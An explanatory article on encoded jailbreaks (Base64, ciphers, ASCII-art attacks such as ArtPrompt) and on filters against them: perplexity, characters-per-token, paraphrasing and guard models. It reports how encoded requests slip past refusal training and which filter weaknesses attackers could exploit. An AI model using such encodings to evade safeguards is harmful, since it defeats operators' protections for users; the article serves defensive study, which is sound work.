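# Input and output screening against encoded jailbreak prompts

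## What is an encoded jailbreak, and why do safety-trained models miss it?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. An encoded jailbreak disguises the request by writing it in Base64, a simple cipher or altered spelling, or by drawing it in large letters made of keyboard characters (ASCII art). The model can often still work out the meaning. But it was trained to refuse requests written in ordinary sentences, and the filters around it mostly look for those too, so the disguised request may get past both.

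### The parts of a deployed system

Take a restaurant with a chatbot on its website. The bot handles bookings, answers questions about allergens, and must never reveal the recipe of the house sauce. A customer's message, the prompt, goes through a chain:

prompt → input filter → safety-tuned model → output filter → user

The input filter checks the prompt before the model answers. The safety-tuned model is a language model that its developer has trained to refuse certain requests. The output filter checks the answer, either while the model writes it or before the customer sees it. Many real systems lack one of the filters, and some have several of each. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) lists anomaly detectors and prompt sanitisers among the usual parts of such systems, and describes the detectors as typically classifiers or language models specialised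 in safety.

A classifier is a program that assigns a label, here "safe" or "unsafe". Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold that the operator chooses. A stricter threshold blocks more attacks but also more legitimate requests, so any test of a filter needs two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that the filter wrongly flags. If the restaurant blocks every message containing the word "sauce", a guest who asks whether the sauce contains nuts gets no reply, which is a false positive. At 10,000 legitimate messages a day, a false-positive rate of 1% means 100 wrongly flagged messages a day.

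The attack success rate is the harder of the two to pin down, because somebody has to decide what counts as success. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 330 answers to jailbreak prompts, none of which contained an open refusal, and labelled by hand whether each one provided what the prompt asked for. Only about one in five did. They then ran the scoring methods of earlier papers on the same answers. One method recognised 26% of the real successes. Another recognised 99% of them, but fewer than a quarter of the answers it counted as successes were real ones. The measured effect of a defence also depends on how a test defines and detects success (*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, 2026). Percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and each one needs to be reported with its scoring rule.

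Both the model and the filter process text as tokens, which range from one character to a whole word. A common word such as "sauce" may well be a single token, but an unusual spelling of it breaks into several fragments that have little to do with food.

### Families of encoding

Base64 is a standard way to write any data in plain characters, used for e-mail attachments among other things. It takes three bytes at a time, splits their 24 bits into four groups of six, and writes each group as one of 64 printable characters. The word "sauce" has five letters, so the last block is one byte short and an equals sign fills the gap, giving c2F1Y2U=. With a space in front, the same word becomes IHNhdWNl. A blocklist of Base64 strings would need several entries for every forbidden word, which is one reason simple blocklists do badly against encoded prompts.

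A Caesar cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of three, "sauce" becomes "vdxfh". ASCII art can instead draw the word in large letters, each several lines high, with asterisks for the strokes and spaces for the background. A person can read the word at a glance, but a program that goes through the characters in order finds only asterisks and spaces.

| Family | "Sauce" in this form | What it takes to recover the word |
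|---|---|---|
| Standard encodings (Base64, Morse code) | c2F1Y2U= | A fixed, public table |
| Simple ciphers (Caesar, reversed alphabet) | vdxfh | The key, or a few guesses |
| Altered spelling (digits for letters, missing vowels, stray punctuation) | s4uc3 | Tolerance for noise |
| Drawn text (ASCII art) | Large letters made of asterisks | A view of the text in two dimensions |

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) sorts disguises by whether they work on single characters (ciphers), words (Pig Latin or synonyms) or whole prompts (translation into another language). Giarrusso and colleagues add look-alike letters from other alphabets and instructions hidden in code comments or data fields. Synonyms and translations are borderline cases, since they change the words themselves and a decoding table can't reverse them. The difference matters because in *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps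 Through Mathematical Encoding* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026), rule-based formatting succeeded about as often as the plain request (11% against 10%), while a thorough rewriting by a second language model succeeded 46% of the time.

### Mismatched generalisation

A language model is first pretrained to predict text from an enormous and varied collection, which includes Base64 strings, Morse code and deliberately odd spelling. Safety training comes later and uses far less material, nearly all of it in natural language. As a result, the model can follow instructions in formats that its refusal training never covered, which Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalisation.

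In the restaurant's case, the developer has trained the model on many customer requests for the sauce recipe, rewarding a polite refusal each time. None of those requests wrote "sauce" in Base64, as c2F1Y2U=. The model can decode that string because its pretraining text contained plenty of Base64, but little in its safety training connects the string with a refusal.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea on 32 harmful prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, the companies' own attempts to break their systems. Safety training had been meant to cover these requests. Written plainly, they succeeded 3% of the time against GPT-4 and never against Claude v1.3. In Base64, they succeeded 34% of the time against GPT-4 and 38% against Claude v1.3. The models also answered in Base64, which is a problem for any filter on the output. Human graders counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever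 its quality.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the smaller model in the test, complied with the Base64 version only 3% of the time, no more often than with the plain request. The low rate was due to the model's failure to make sense of the input, not to better safety, and 91% of its answers were unclear. GPT-4 had similar trouble with ROT13, a Caesar cipher with a shift of 13, and 62% of its answers were unclear. An encoding is therefore dangerous when the model can read it well enough to comply and safety training has not covered it. A more capable model can read more formats, so the number of dangerous ones may grow. Wei and colleagues expected this in 2023 and suggested that GPT-5 might follow instructions in ROT13, which GPT-4 could not do reliably.

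Developers can add each new format to the safety training, and this helps against that format. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role play, and it refused every role-play prompt in the test, but Base64 prompts still worked on it.

Mismatched generalisation is a good but unproven explanation. Wei and colleagues could confirm it only indirectly because they had no access to the training data of GPT-4 or Claude. They also described a second weakness, competing objectives, in which a prompt sets the model's tendency to be helpful against its safety training. Many real attacks use both. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treated the pair as a prominent hypothesis and described the exact reasons for failure as not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates the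 explanation as overfitting, in which the model learns the patterns in its limited safety-training data too closely to handle unknown ones.

A filter can also miss encoded requests that the model it protects understands. Because it runs on every message, operators prefer a small, cheap model, which can read fewer formats than a large one. Wei and colleagues noted that a model unable to decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it. If a developer had used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the input filter for GPT-4 in 2023, the filter would have failed to understand most Base64 prompts that GPT-4 could follow. Wei and colleagues proposed "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect, but this is expensive for an operator that handles millions of messages a day.

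### ArtPrompt

The best-known encoded jailbreak, *ArtPrompt* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), leaves most of a harmful request in plain words and replaces only the word most likely to trigger a refusal, drawing its letters in ASCII art. In the restaurant's chat window, the question would be in plain text except for "sauce", which would appear as a block of asterisks.

They tested this on five models with 50 instructions from AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. GPT-4 graded every answer for harm on a scale from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The versions with drawings succeeded 52% of the time on average, compared with 1% for the plain requests. Four other published attacks averaged between 14% and 28% in the same test. The 52% figure is for an attacker who can use various lettering styles; with a single style, the average was 36%.

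Before testing the attack, Jiang and colleagues measured how well the models read ASCII art. Their benchmark has 8,424 drawings of single letters and digits, and 8,000 drawings of strings of two to four characters. For strings, accuracy gives credit only for a perfect reading, while the match ratio gives credit for each correct character. A model that read "sauce" as "sance" would score 0 on accuracy and 80% on the match ratio.

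| Model | Single characters read | Whole strings read | Characters right within strings | Success of plain request | Success of ArtPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14% | 0.1% | 53% | 0% | 78% |
| Gemini Pro | 13% | 0.3% | 14% | 6% | 76% |
| Claude 2 | 11% | 0.3% | 22% | 0% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 25% | 3% | 20% | 0% | 32% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 1% | 0.4% | 4% | 0% | 20% |

GPT-4 performed best in this table, but it correctly identified only 25% of single characters and 3% of short strings. These results leave open how a model can act on a word that it cannot read.

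Part of the answer is that the model doesn't need to read the whole word, because the rest of the sentence is in plain language and narrows the possibilities. For example, a reader can guess that a request for a restaurant's secret "s-something-u-something-e" recipe means "sauce". The benchmark's strings were bare sequences of characters, without this context. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) gives an example from a different encoding, the Caesar cipher. A model had to decode a sentence advising patients with hypertension to monitor their blood pressure. It decoded "patients with hypertension" as "patience with your expectations" but got the rest right, so the subject was still clear from "blood pressure".

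Jiang and colleagues also suggest that the model concentrates so much on working out the drawing that it neglects safety considerations. Their experiments do not isolate this effect, but they do show that legibility matters. When the researchers arranged the drawings in a way that was probably harder for the models to read, average attack success fell from 52% to 31%. Across the five models, success rises roughly with the share of characters read correctly within strings, although Gemini Pro is an exception and five models is a very small sample. Success does not rise in the same way with the share of strings read entirely correctly, since GPT-3.5 read almost none in full and was the most vulnerable model.

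The 52% is a rough estimate, since the test used 50 instructions and each one moves a model's result by two percentage points. The grade also measures how harmful an answer is, which is slightly different from whether it answers the hidden request. When Huang and colleagues re-tested a range of jailbreaks with a stricter rule, several did much worse than their inventors had reported, because the models had willingly answered something other than the original question. Even after a large downward correction, ArtPrompt's result would still be far above 1%.

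### What the models of 2026 can read

ASCII art is still hard for models to read. In *Perceptual Gaps*, Chong (2026) tested whether it could be used to tell humans from bots, giving 500 drawings of random strings, 7 to 15 characters long, to models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the models read a single string in full. The best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, produced strings that were on average 39% similar to the right answer when it received the drawing as text, and 55% similar when it received an image. The likely reason is that a model takes in text as one long sequence of tokens, so the pieces of a letter's vertical stroke, which are on different lines, end up far apart in the sequence.

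Models do worst on random strings, which give them nothing to guess from, and better when the task allows guessing. In *ASCIIBench*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick the subject of an ASCII picture from four options, so blind guessing would score 25%. The stronger models scored 60% to 76% from the text alone and 76% to 77% from an image. *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) found that models read ASCII diagrams better than they draw them, with 12% to 50% of the spatial relations in their drawings correct. ASCII art is therefore probably less useful to an attacker for encoding the model's answer than for encoding the request. Reading an attacker's word in an otherwise legible sentence is easier than reading Chong's random strings but harder than choosing from four options, and arguably closer in difficulty to the multiple-choice task.

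The filters have the same difficulty. In *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art*, Hua and West (2026) tested eight vision-language models as content moderators by showing them images of harmful words drawn in ASCII art. On average, the models detected 45% of the words in the easiest of eight drawing styles and 6% in the hardest. Performance varied widely between models. The best detected 79% in the easiest style, while the weakest detected almost none in most styles. Hua and West counted a word as detected when the model described the mood of the image as negative, which is an indirect measure. The results still suggest that using a vision model is not enough to screen for harmful text drawn this way.

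Progress on ciphers has been much faster. In 2025 models could handle the codes common in their training text and few others. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that they could decode Morse code and a Caesar shift of three, but failed when the letters were swapped according to an arbitrary key. As late as March 2026, *Rashid* (2026), a study of how models learn unfamiliar languages from examples, described them as far from able to undo an unknown substitution cipher when the underlying language was also unknown. The model it tested mostly guessed English, even when the text was Hindi or Turkish.

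In autumn 2026, Carter Church, an engineer at the security firm SentinelOne, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a coded 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals that had gone without a full reading for 217 years. The model solved it in about six hours. Working from one blurry scan, it both transcribed the marks and broke the code, jobs that different specialists normally do (The News International, *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours*, 2026). Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, told AFP in October that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September, though some tough ones with little related material remain (AFP, in The Straits Times, *'Mixed feelings'*, 2026).

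The protected model may now be able to decipher a message in a code that no one has explained to it, which a small classifier with a fraction of a second per message cannot do. But the decipherment took six hours of work, and Church himself attributed the success to persistence. A chatbot that answers within seconds is unlikely to break a difficult cipher, so the encodings that matter most in ordinary chat are still those a model can read almost immediately. Systems that let a model work on a task for hours are more exposed to difficult ciphers.

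Current models may be less vulnerable to the attack of 2024, since newer models generally resist jailbreaks better. Huang and colleagues ran 11 published jailbreak methods against 12 GPT and Llama models and found lower success rates on the newer ones. Encoding on its own has also looked weak in some recent tests. When Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students attack a small Italian model, encoding and obfuscation succeeded 9.4% of the time, the lowest rate among seven families of technique, compared with 6.4% for requests that used no technique. But a model of that size may be unable to decode much, as GPT-3.5 was with Base64, in which case the low rate is little evidence of safety.

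Models have become more resistant to encoded jailbreaks, but unevenly. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found role play, injected instructions and automatically optimised prompts to be the most effective methods against recent models. Yet methods based on Base64 still multiplied the success rate by 4.4 on Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), three years after Wei and colleagues had described the trick. None of these tests repeats ArtPrompt on the models of late 2026, so the 52% describes only older models, and the current success rate is unknown.

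Jiang and colleagues had already tried three simple defenses in 2024: a perplexity filter, which looks for unusual text, and two ways of rewriting the prompt before the model receives it. None stopped the attack, and they concluded there was an "urgent need for more advanced defense mechanisms". For an operator who cannot retrain the model, that means extra screening of both prompts and answers.

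## Can a filter recognise encoded text without reading it?

A filter can detect that a message is encoded without decoding it. The string c2F1Y2U= looks unlike anything a restaurant guest would normally write, and a program can measure how unusual it is without knowing that it stands for "sauce". Filters that measure only how unusual a text is need little compute and no list of codes. Developers have mainly measured how well a language model can predict the text and how many tokens a tokenizer splits it into.

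### Perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity measures how well these predictions fit a particular text. For a text x of t tokens, Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, use the standard definition:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

The sum runs over all t tokens, and p is the probability the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. The formula averages the logarithms of these probabilities, then exponentiates the negative of that average. A perplexity of 50 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens.

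A text of four tokens with the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, because the product of the probabilities is 1/256 and the fourth root of 256 is 4. If the third token were ten thousand times less likely, at 1/80,000, the perplexity would be ten times higher, at 40. In a text of 40 tokens, the same change to one token would raise the perplexity by only 26%, because the average would include 39 other tokens.

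*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives perplexity scores from GPT-2, the small 2019 model that many perplexity filters use. "This film is good" scores 137, "This film is bad" scores 237, and "This film is goodd", with a typo, scores 1,045. The typo makes the score nearly eight times as high without changing the meaning, while reversing the meaning less than doubles it.

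### Where to put the threshold

A perplexity filter flags every prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. Researchers first proposed it for language models in 2023, against GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an attack quite different from the encoded jailbreak. In GCG, a program searches for a string of tokens, usually gibberish, that makes the model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. Alon and Kamfonas generated 1,407 prompts with such strings, and nearly 90% had a GPT-2 perplexity above 1,000.

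Alon and Kamfonas also scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Most scored far lower than the attacks, but some scored ten times as high. These were typically short messages containing code, mathematics, misspellings, foreign words or odd symbols. The best single threshold was 997. Adding prompt length as a second feature worked better, because the attacks were long and the high-scoring ordinary prompts were mostly short. A small classifier using both features caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks in the test set. It missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which were about as predictable as normal text. They suggested trying the method on ciphers and Base64 but did not test this.

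Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, instead set the threshold at the highest perplexity among the plainly worded harmful requests in AdvBench. All of those requests then pass the filter, which makes sense if the safety-tuned model can be relied on to refuse them and the filter only has to catch stranger text. This rule has become common, and *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) still calibrates its filter this way, again with GPT-2.

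In Jain and colleagues' test, the filter caught nearly every GCG prompt but also flagged about 6% of the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval, a collection for testing how helpful models are.

The same study also tested a windowed filter, because a long prompt can dilute a short odd passage. This version cuts the prompt into chunks of ten tokens, computes the perplexity of each, and flags the prompt if any chunk is above the threshold. When attackers who knew about the filter had their search program also try to keep perplexity low, the resulting strings nearly always got past the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% got past the windowed one. The windowed filter flagged 9% of ordinary instructions on average, and between 2% and 16% depending on which model computed the perplexity. The more recent *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*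 examines single tokens and takes their neighbours into account.

The threshold has no natural value. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (Wong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) sets it at 90 in a small demonstration using a reduced version of GPT-2. A question about baking a chocolate cake scored 79 and passed, while a plainly worded harmful request scored 102 and failed. The gap is narrow, and the demonstration's four prompts are too few to show that it would hold. Going by the GPT-2 scores above, "This film is good" would fail at a threshold of 90, and the version with the typing error would fail even at 1,000.

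### Counting pairs of tokens

Running a neural network on every message takes computing time, and it is hard to tell why the network scored a text as unlikely. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024; published at ICML 2025) replaces the network with a table of counts. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens, and the table records how often each pair of tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of text.

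The probability of "sauce" after "house" is roughly the number of times "house sauce" occurs divided by the number of times "house" occurs. If "house" occurred a million times and "house sauce" 200 times, the probability would be 1 in 5,000. The filter looks up each pair in the prompt and computes the perplexity over windows of eight tokens, with a threshold set so that 99.9% of real text passes. An operator can see why a message was suspicious by checking which pairs were rare.

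Boreiko and colleagues built this table-based filter mainly to compare attacks on equal terms, by adapting each attack until it stayed under the filter's threshold. Some adapted attacks still worked, so the filter hinders attackers but doesn't stop all of them.

### Why ASCII art gets past a perplexity filter

A perplexity filter did little to stop ArtPrompt, an attack that uses ASCII art, even though ASCII art looks very unusual to a person. Jiang and colleagues put the filter in front of the five models they attacked, with 50 requests per model, and successful attacks fell from 129 out of 250 (52%) to 125 (50%). Successes fell by two on GPT-4 and by one each on Claude 2 and Llama 2, and did not change on GPT-3.5 or Gemini Pro.

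According to the appendix on defence settings, the filter computed GPT-2 perplexity over the whole prompt and refused any prompt that scored 175.57 or more. This threshold was the highest score among the plain AdvBench requests in the test, as in Jain and colleagues' rule. The paper does not list the scores of the ArtPrompt prompts, so any explanation of why they passed is partly inference.

Drawings made of text symbols probably have low perplexity mainly because they are repetitive. After a dozen asterisks in a row, a language model gives another asterisk a high probability. Alon and Kamfonas's results include incidental evidence for this. Their search program started from a string of 20 exclamation marks, and some prompts still ended with that string when the search finished. Those prompts scored below 18, about a tenth of Jiang and colleagues' threshold. A drawing is less regular than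 a row of exclamation marks, but it still consists largely of repeated symbols and spaces.

The average also helps the attacker. ArtPrompt leaves most of the request in ordinary English, and a drawing can take up as many tokens as the sentence around it. As an invented example, suppose 100 tokens of English have a perplexity of 64 and 100 tokens of drawing have a perplexity of 4. The whole prompt then has a perplexity of 16, lower than the English alone, so the drawing makes the prompt look more normal to the filter.

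Finally, the threshold is based on short sentences. A model predicts the start of a text badly because it has little context, so short prompts tend to score high, as Alon and Kamfonas found. A threshold just high enough to pass the strangest one-sentence request is therefore lenient for a prompt many times longer.

A later test found a larger but still partial effect. *ArtPerception* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tried another ASCII-art attack with 160 harmful requests. A perplexity filter reduced its success rate from 41% to 29% on GPT-4o, from 25% to 17.5% on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and from 61% to 45% on DeepSeek-V3, so well over half of the attacks that would have succeeded without the filter still did. The two results do not contradict each other, because this test used different drawings and models from those of Jiang and colleagues.

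### Counting characters per token

The second measure needs no language model. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), of the software company JFrog, divide the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens. A low value suggests that the text is encoded. They call the method CPT-Filtering, for characters per token.

The reason is how tokenizers learn their vocabulary. Most current models use byte-pair encoding. Its training procedure starts with single bytes, finds the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large collection of text, and merges that pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full. The four tokenizers in Zychlinski and Kainan's test have vocabularies of about 128,000 to 262,000 tokens.

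In English, "s" and "a" often appear next to each other, so the tokenizer merges them, and after a few more merges "sauce" can become a single five-character token. Its Caesar-shifted form, "vdxfh", hardly ever occurs in the training text, so no merge produces a token for it and the tokenizer splits it into pieces of one or two characters.

Zychlinski and Kainan illustrate this with a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits it into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar shift of three, the passage still has 613 characters but takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The protected model has to tokenize the prompt anyway, so the filter adds only a division and a comparison with the threshold.

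For a larger test, they collected 19,816 English prompts from seven public datasets and encoded each one in five ways:

- Base64
- a Caesar cipher with a shift of three
- reversed text
- digits in place of similar-looking letters (leetspeak)
- binary digits

Including the originals, there are roughly 120,000 prompts. For each tokenizer, they looked for the threshold that best separated the originals from all the encoded versions. The last column in this table is an estimate based on their figures and is explained below.

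| Tokenizer | Threshold (characters per token) | Accuracy on the whole dataset | Accuracy on plain prompts and one encoding (Base64, Caesar, leetspeak or binary) | Accuracy on plain and reversed prompts | Plain prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 0.8% |
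| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.1% | 1.2% |

### What 99.8% accuracy means

Zychlinski and Kainan call these results near-perfect, and they are very good for detecting fully encoded text. But accuracy is a poor guide to the false-positive rate here because five sixths of the dataset is encoded, so a filter that flagged everything would be 83% accurate.

At 99.8% accuracy, the filter makes about 240 errors on the whole dataset. If all of them were plain prompts wrongly flagged, the false-positive rate would be 240 out of 19,816, or 1.2%. The results for each encoding allow a closer estimate. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, accuracy on plain and Base64 prompts is 99.6%, or about 160 errors among some 39,600 prompts. Accuracy is the same for Caesar, leetspeak and binary. The filter is unlikely to miss equal numbers of prompts in four such different encodings, so it probably misses almost none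 and wrongly flags the same 160 plain prompts each time. That would make the false-positive rate 0.8%. This estimate is consistent with the total of 240 errors, because reversed text, the hardest encoding, adds about 80 missed prompts.

At 10,000 legitimate messages a day, the restaurant's filter would wrongly flag about 80. Jain and colleagues' perplexity filter would wrongly flag far more, although the two tests used different prompts.

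Real messages would probably produce more false positives than the dataset did. Its prompts come from collections on subjects such as a computer game and ethical decisions, and most are presumably written in clean English. People often paste web links, order numbers, tables and program code into chat windows, and these all break into short tokens. Zychlinski and Kainan also chose each threshold on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy. Because each threshold is a single number and there were 120,000 prompts, this can hardly have inflated the result much, but it means the method has not been tested on unfamiliar traffic.

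The encoded prompts were also easy cases, because each was encoded from beginning to end and the leetspeak version replaced every letter on its list. An attacker may disguise only a single word. If a prompt has 100 tokens of plain English averaging 4.8 characters each and 10 tokens of Base64 averaging 2, its overall average is about 4.5 characters per token, well above all of the thresholds.

Zychlinski and Kainan propose a sliding window for mixed text of this kind. The filter moves along the prompt, computes the average over five tokens at a time, and flags any point where the average falls below the threshold. Such a short window is feasible because they found that the method can recognise encoded text from about three tokens upwards. They demonstrate the window on an example but give no error rate for it, which is a pity because an operator would need this version against prompts like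 ArtPrompt's.

Its false-positive rate is almost certainly higher. A message of 128 tokens contains 124 windows, and any of them could trigger a false alarm. If one window in a thousand did, the filter would flag up to 12% of such messages. The restaurant's filter might flag a guest who books a table and leaves a telephone number, since tokenizers usually split long numbers into pieces of one to three digits. An operator could exempt telephone numbers, but would then have to maintain a list of exemptions.

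### Other scripts

Chinese and Arabic text also has few characters per token, so the simple threshold would misclassify it as encoded English. Zychlinski and Kainan solve this with a second tokenizer, GPT-2's, which learned its vocabulary almost entirely from text in the Latin alphabet. It has no tokens for most Chinese characters, so it splits each into several bytes. None of these pieces is a valid character by itself, so decoding one alone produces at least one placeholder symbol.

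The filter decodes each token separately and divides the total length of the decoded tokens by the length of the original text. The ratio is exactly 1 for ordinary English. The Chinese greeting 你好吗 has three characters but takes six GPT-2 tokens, so its ratio is at least 2. A ratio above 1 therefore indicates another script, and the filter does not apply the English threshold. Base64, leetspeak and the other encodings in the test use only letters, digits and common symbols, so their ratio stays at 1.

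This prevents false alarms on Chinese and Arabic, but it leaves those languages without a check. Zychlinski and Kainan set aside encoded text in other scripts, such as an Arabic Caesar cipher, for lack of evidence that such attacks work. Because the dataset is in English, the false-positive rate is also unknown for other languages that use the Latin alphabet, such as Finnish and Turkish. Both have long words that a tokenizer trained mostly on English may split into many pieces.

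### Unusual but predictable text

Zychlinski and Kainan also compared their measure with perplexity on the same prompts, using three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Perplexity did not clearly separate plain from encoded prompts unless it was combined with characters per token. This is surprising because others have recommended perplexity for this purpose. Wong and colleagues, for example, describe it as a way to identify Base64, but their demonstration uses only plain-language prompts.

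A likely explanation is that encoded text can be unusual but still easy to predict. In binary, almost every character is a 0 or a 1, so a model that has recognised the pattern has few options for the next one. Rows of asterisks in a drawing are also easy to predict. Counting characters per token avoids this problem for binary digits because they form short tokens however predictable they are.

Characters per token may not reliably detect ASCII art, which was not among the five encodings. Long runs of spaces, hyphens and asterisks are common in program code, and byte-pair encoding merges frequent sequences, so many tokenizers have single tokens for such runs. A row of 16 asterisks might be one token, giving more than three times as many characters per token as King's speech. Some drawings would therefore score higher than ordinary text and pass the filter, while others, made of many different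 symbols, would break into short pieces and trigger it. This is an inference from how tokenizers work that no published test has settled, so an operator shouldn't yet count on characters per token to stop ArtPrompt. A rule that looks for several consecutive lines made up mostly of symbols would be a sensible addition, though it would also flag tables and decorative borders.

### What to do with a flagged prompt

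None of these filters detects harm, so an attacker can evade them by writing in fluent English. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. Most of the prompts used role play, invented scenarios or similar devices. They were tested on six open-weight models behind various defences, and the perplexity filter detected none of them in 3,000 test records. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, for malicious instructions hidden in e-mails, a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against unreadable machine-generated strings but poorly against attacks in readable language.

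Blocking harmless text matters as much as missing an attack. A restaurant guest may paste a garbled e-mail into the chat window, or a programmer may ask what a Base64 string means. How often this happens depends on the service. A restaurant's chatbot could perhaps refuse all encoded messages and lose very few bookings, but a coding assistant that did so would refuse too many legitimate requests to be usable.

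For most services, a flag is better used to send the prompt to a slower, more careful check, such as one that decodes it first. Jain and colleagues recommended something similar in 2023, when they found that their filter flagged too many ordinary prompts to be used for blocking. The response to a flag also affects where the threshold should be. Refusing every flagged prompt would turn away 80 legitimate messages a day, which gives the restaurant a reason to make the filter more lenient. If flagged prompts instead go to a second check that takes half a second, the 80 guests will hardly notice, and the restaurant can set a stricter threshold that catches more partly encoded prompts. Messages without a flag still need the usual screening, because passing the filter shows only that they look like ordinary text.

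## Can a filter decode the prompt before judging it?

A statistical check can flag c2F1Y2U= as unusual, but only a decoder can show that it means "sauce". Developers have tried altering every prompt slightly, hoping to break any encoding but leave ordinary requests understandable. They have also tried recovering the plain text and giving it to a classifier.

### Paraphrasing and retokenisation

In paraphrasing, a second language model rewrites the prompt, and the protected model receives only the rewrite. Retokenisation keeps the characters but splits them into different tokens. The usual method, BPE-dropout, randomly skips some of the tokenizer's merges, so "sauce" might reach the model as "sa" and "uce" instead of one token.

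Jain and colleagues tested both in 2023 against GCG, whose gibberish strings depend on an exact sequence of tokens. *LightDefense* (2025) still uses both as standard comparisons, with GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser and 20% of merges skipped. Jiang and colleagues used the same settings against ArtPrompt, with 50 requests per model:

| Model | ArtPrompt success, no defence | With paraphrasing | With retokenisation |
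|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78% | 70% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 32% | 36% | 56% |
| Claude 2 | 52% | 8% | 30% |
| Gemini Pro | 76% | 52% | 86% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 20% | 30% | 32% |
| Average | 52% | 39% | 52% |

Retokenisation left the total unchanged at 129 successes out of 250, because the gains on GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 cancelled out the losses on the other three models. Paraphrasing did better on average, but it helped the attack slightly on GPT-4 and clearly on Llama 2. Against an attacker limited to one lettering style, paraphrasing cut the average success rate from 36% to 17%, and retokenisation cut it to 29%.

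Jiang and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing disrupts the arrangement of symbols in the drawing. They conjecture that retokenisation adds spaces that amount to a new lettering style, which is even less likely to trigger a refusal. They tested neither explanation.

Their refusal figures support the first explanation. Claude 2 refused 40% of the ArtPrompt prompts without a defence and only 30% after paraphrasing, yet its average harm score fell from 3.4 to 1.6 out of 5. It answered more often but less harmfully, probably because paraphrasing had lost the hidden word. In the restaurant's case, GPT-3.5 might turn the drawing of "sauce" into "the item shown above", and the chatbot would reply with something vague about the menu. This protection depends on the paraphraser misreading the drawing, because a faithful copy would preserve the attack.

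Paraphrasing also alters legitimate prompts. If a guest asks the chatbot to check the spelling of an allergy note, the paraphraser may correct the mistakes before the chatbot sees them. Because Jiang and colleagues tested only drawings, their results cannot be carried over to Base64 or ciphers.

### Guard models and what they can read

In the second approach, the recovered text is usually judged by a guard model, a separate language model trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. The best-known one is Meta's Llama Guard. The filter puts the customer's message in a fixed template with a description of the task, and the model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" as its first word. If it is "unsafe", the filter blocks the message before it reaches the chatbot.

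Llama Guard detects harmful requests fairly well in plain English but very badly when they are encoded. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version with 8 billion parameters flagged 82% of harmful requests written in plain English, 2.5% of those encoded in Base64, and 4.8% of those encoded with a Caesar cipher.

The likely reason is that a model of this size cannot read the encoded text. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) excluded Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of the same size, from a Base64 experiment because it could not decode the strings. None of the models in that study could decode ROT13. Ordinary software can decode Base64 with a tiny fraction of the computation a larger guard model would need.

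### DecipherGuard step by step

DecipherGuard adds a layer that turns encoded text back into plain language before Llama Guard screens it. Yang and colleagues developed it with Transurban, a toll-road operator that wants to screen its customer chatbot's messages without sending them to an outside service. The layer handles Base64, the Caesar cipher and Zulu, which attackers use because safety training includes little of it.

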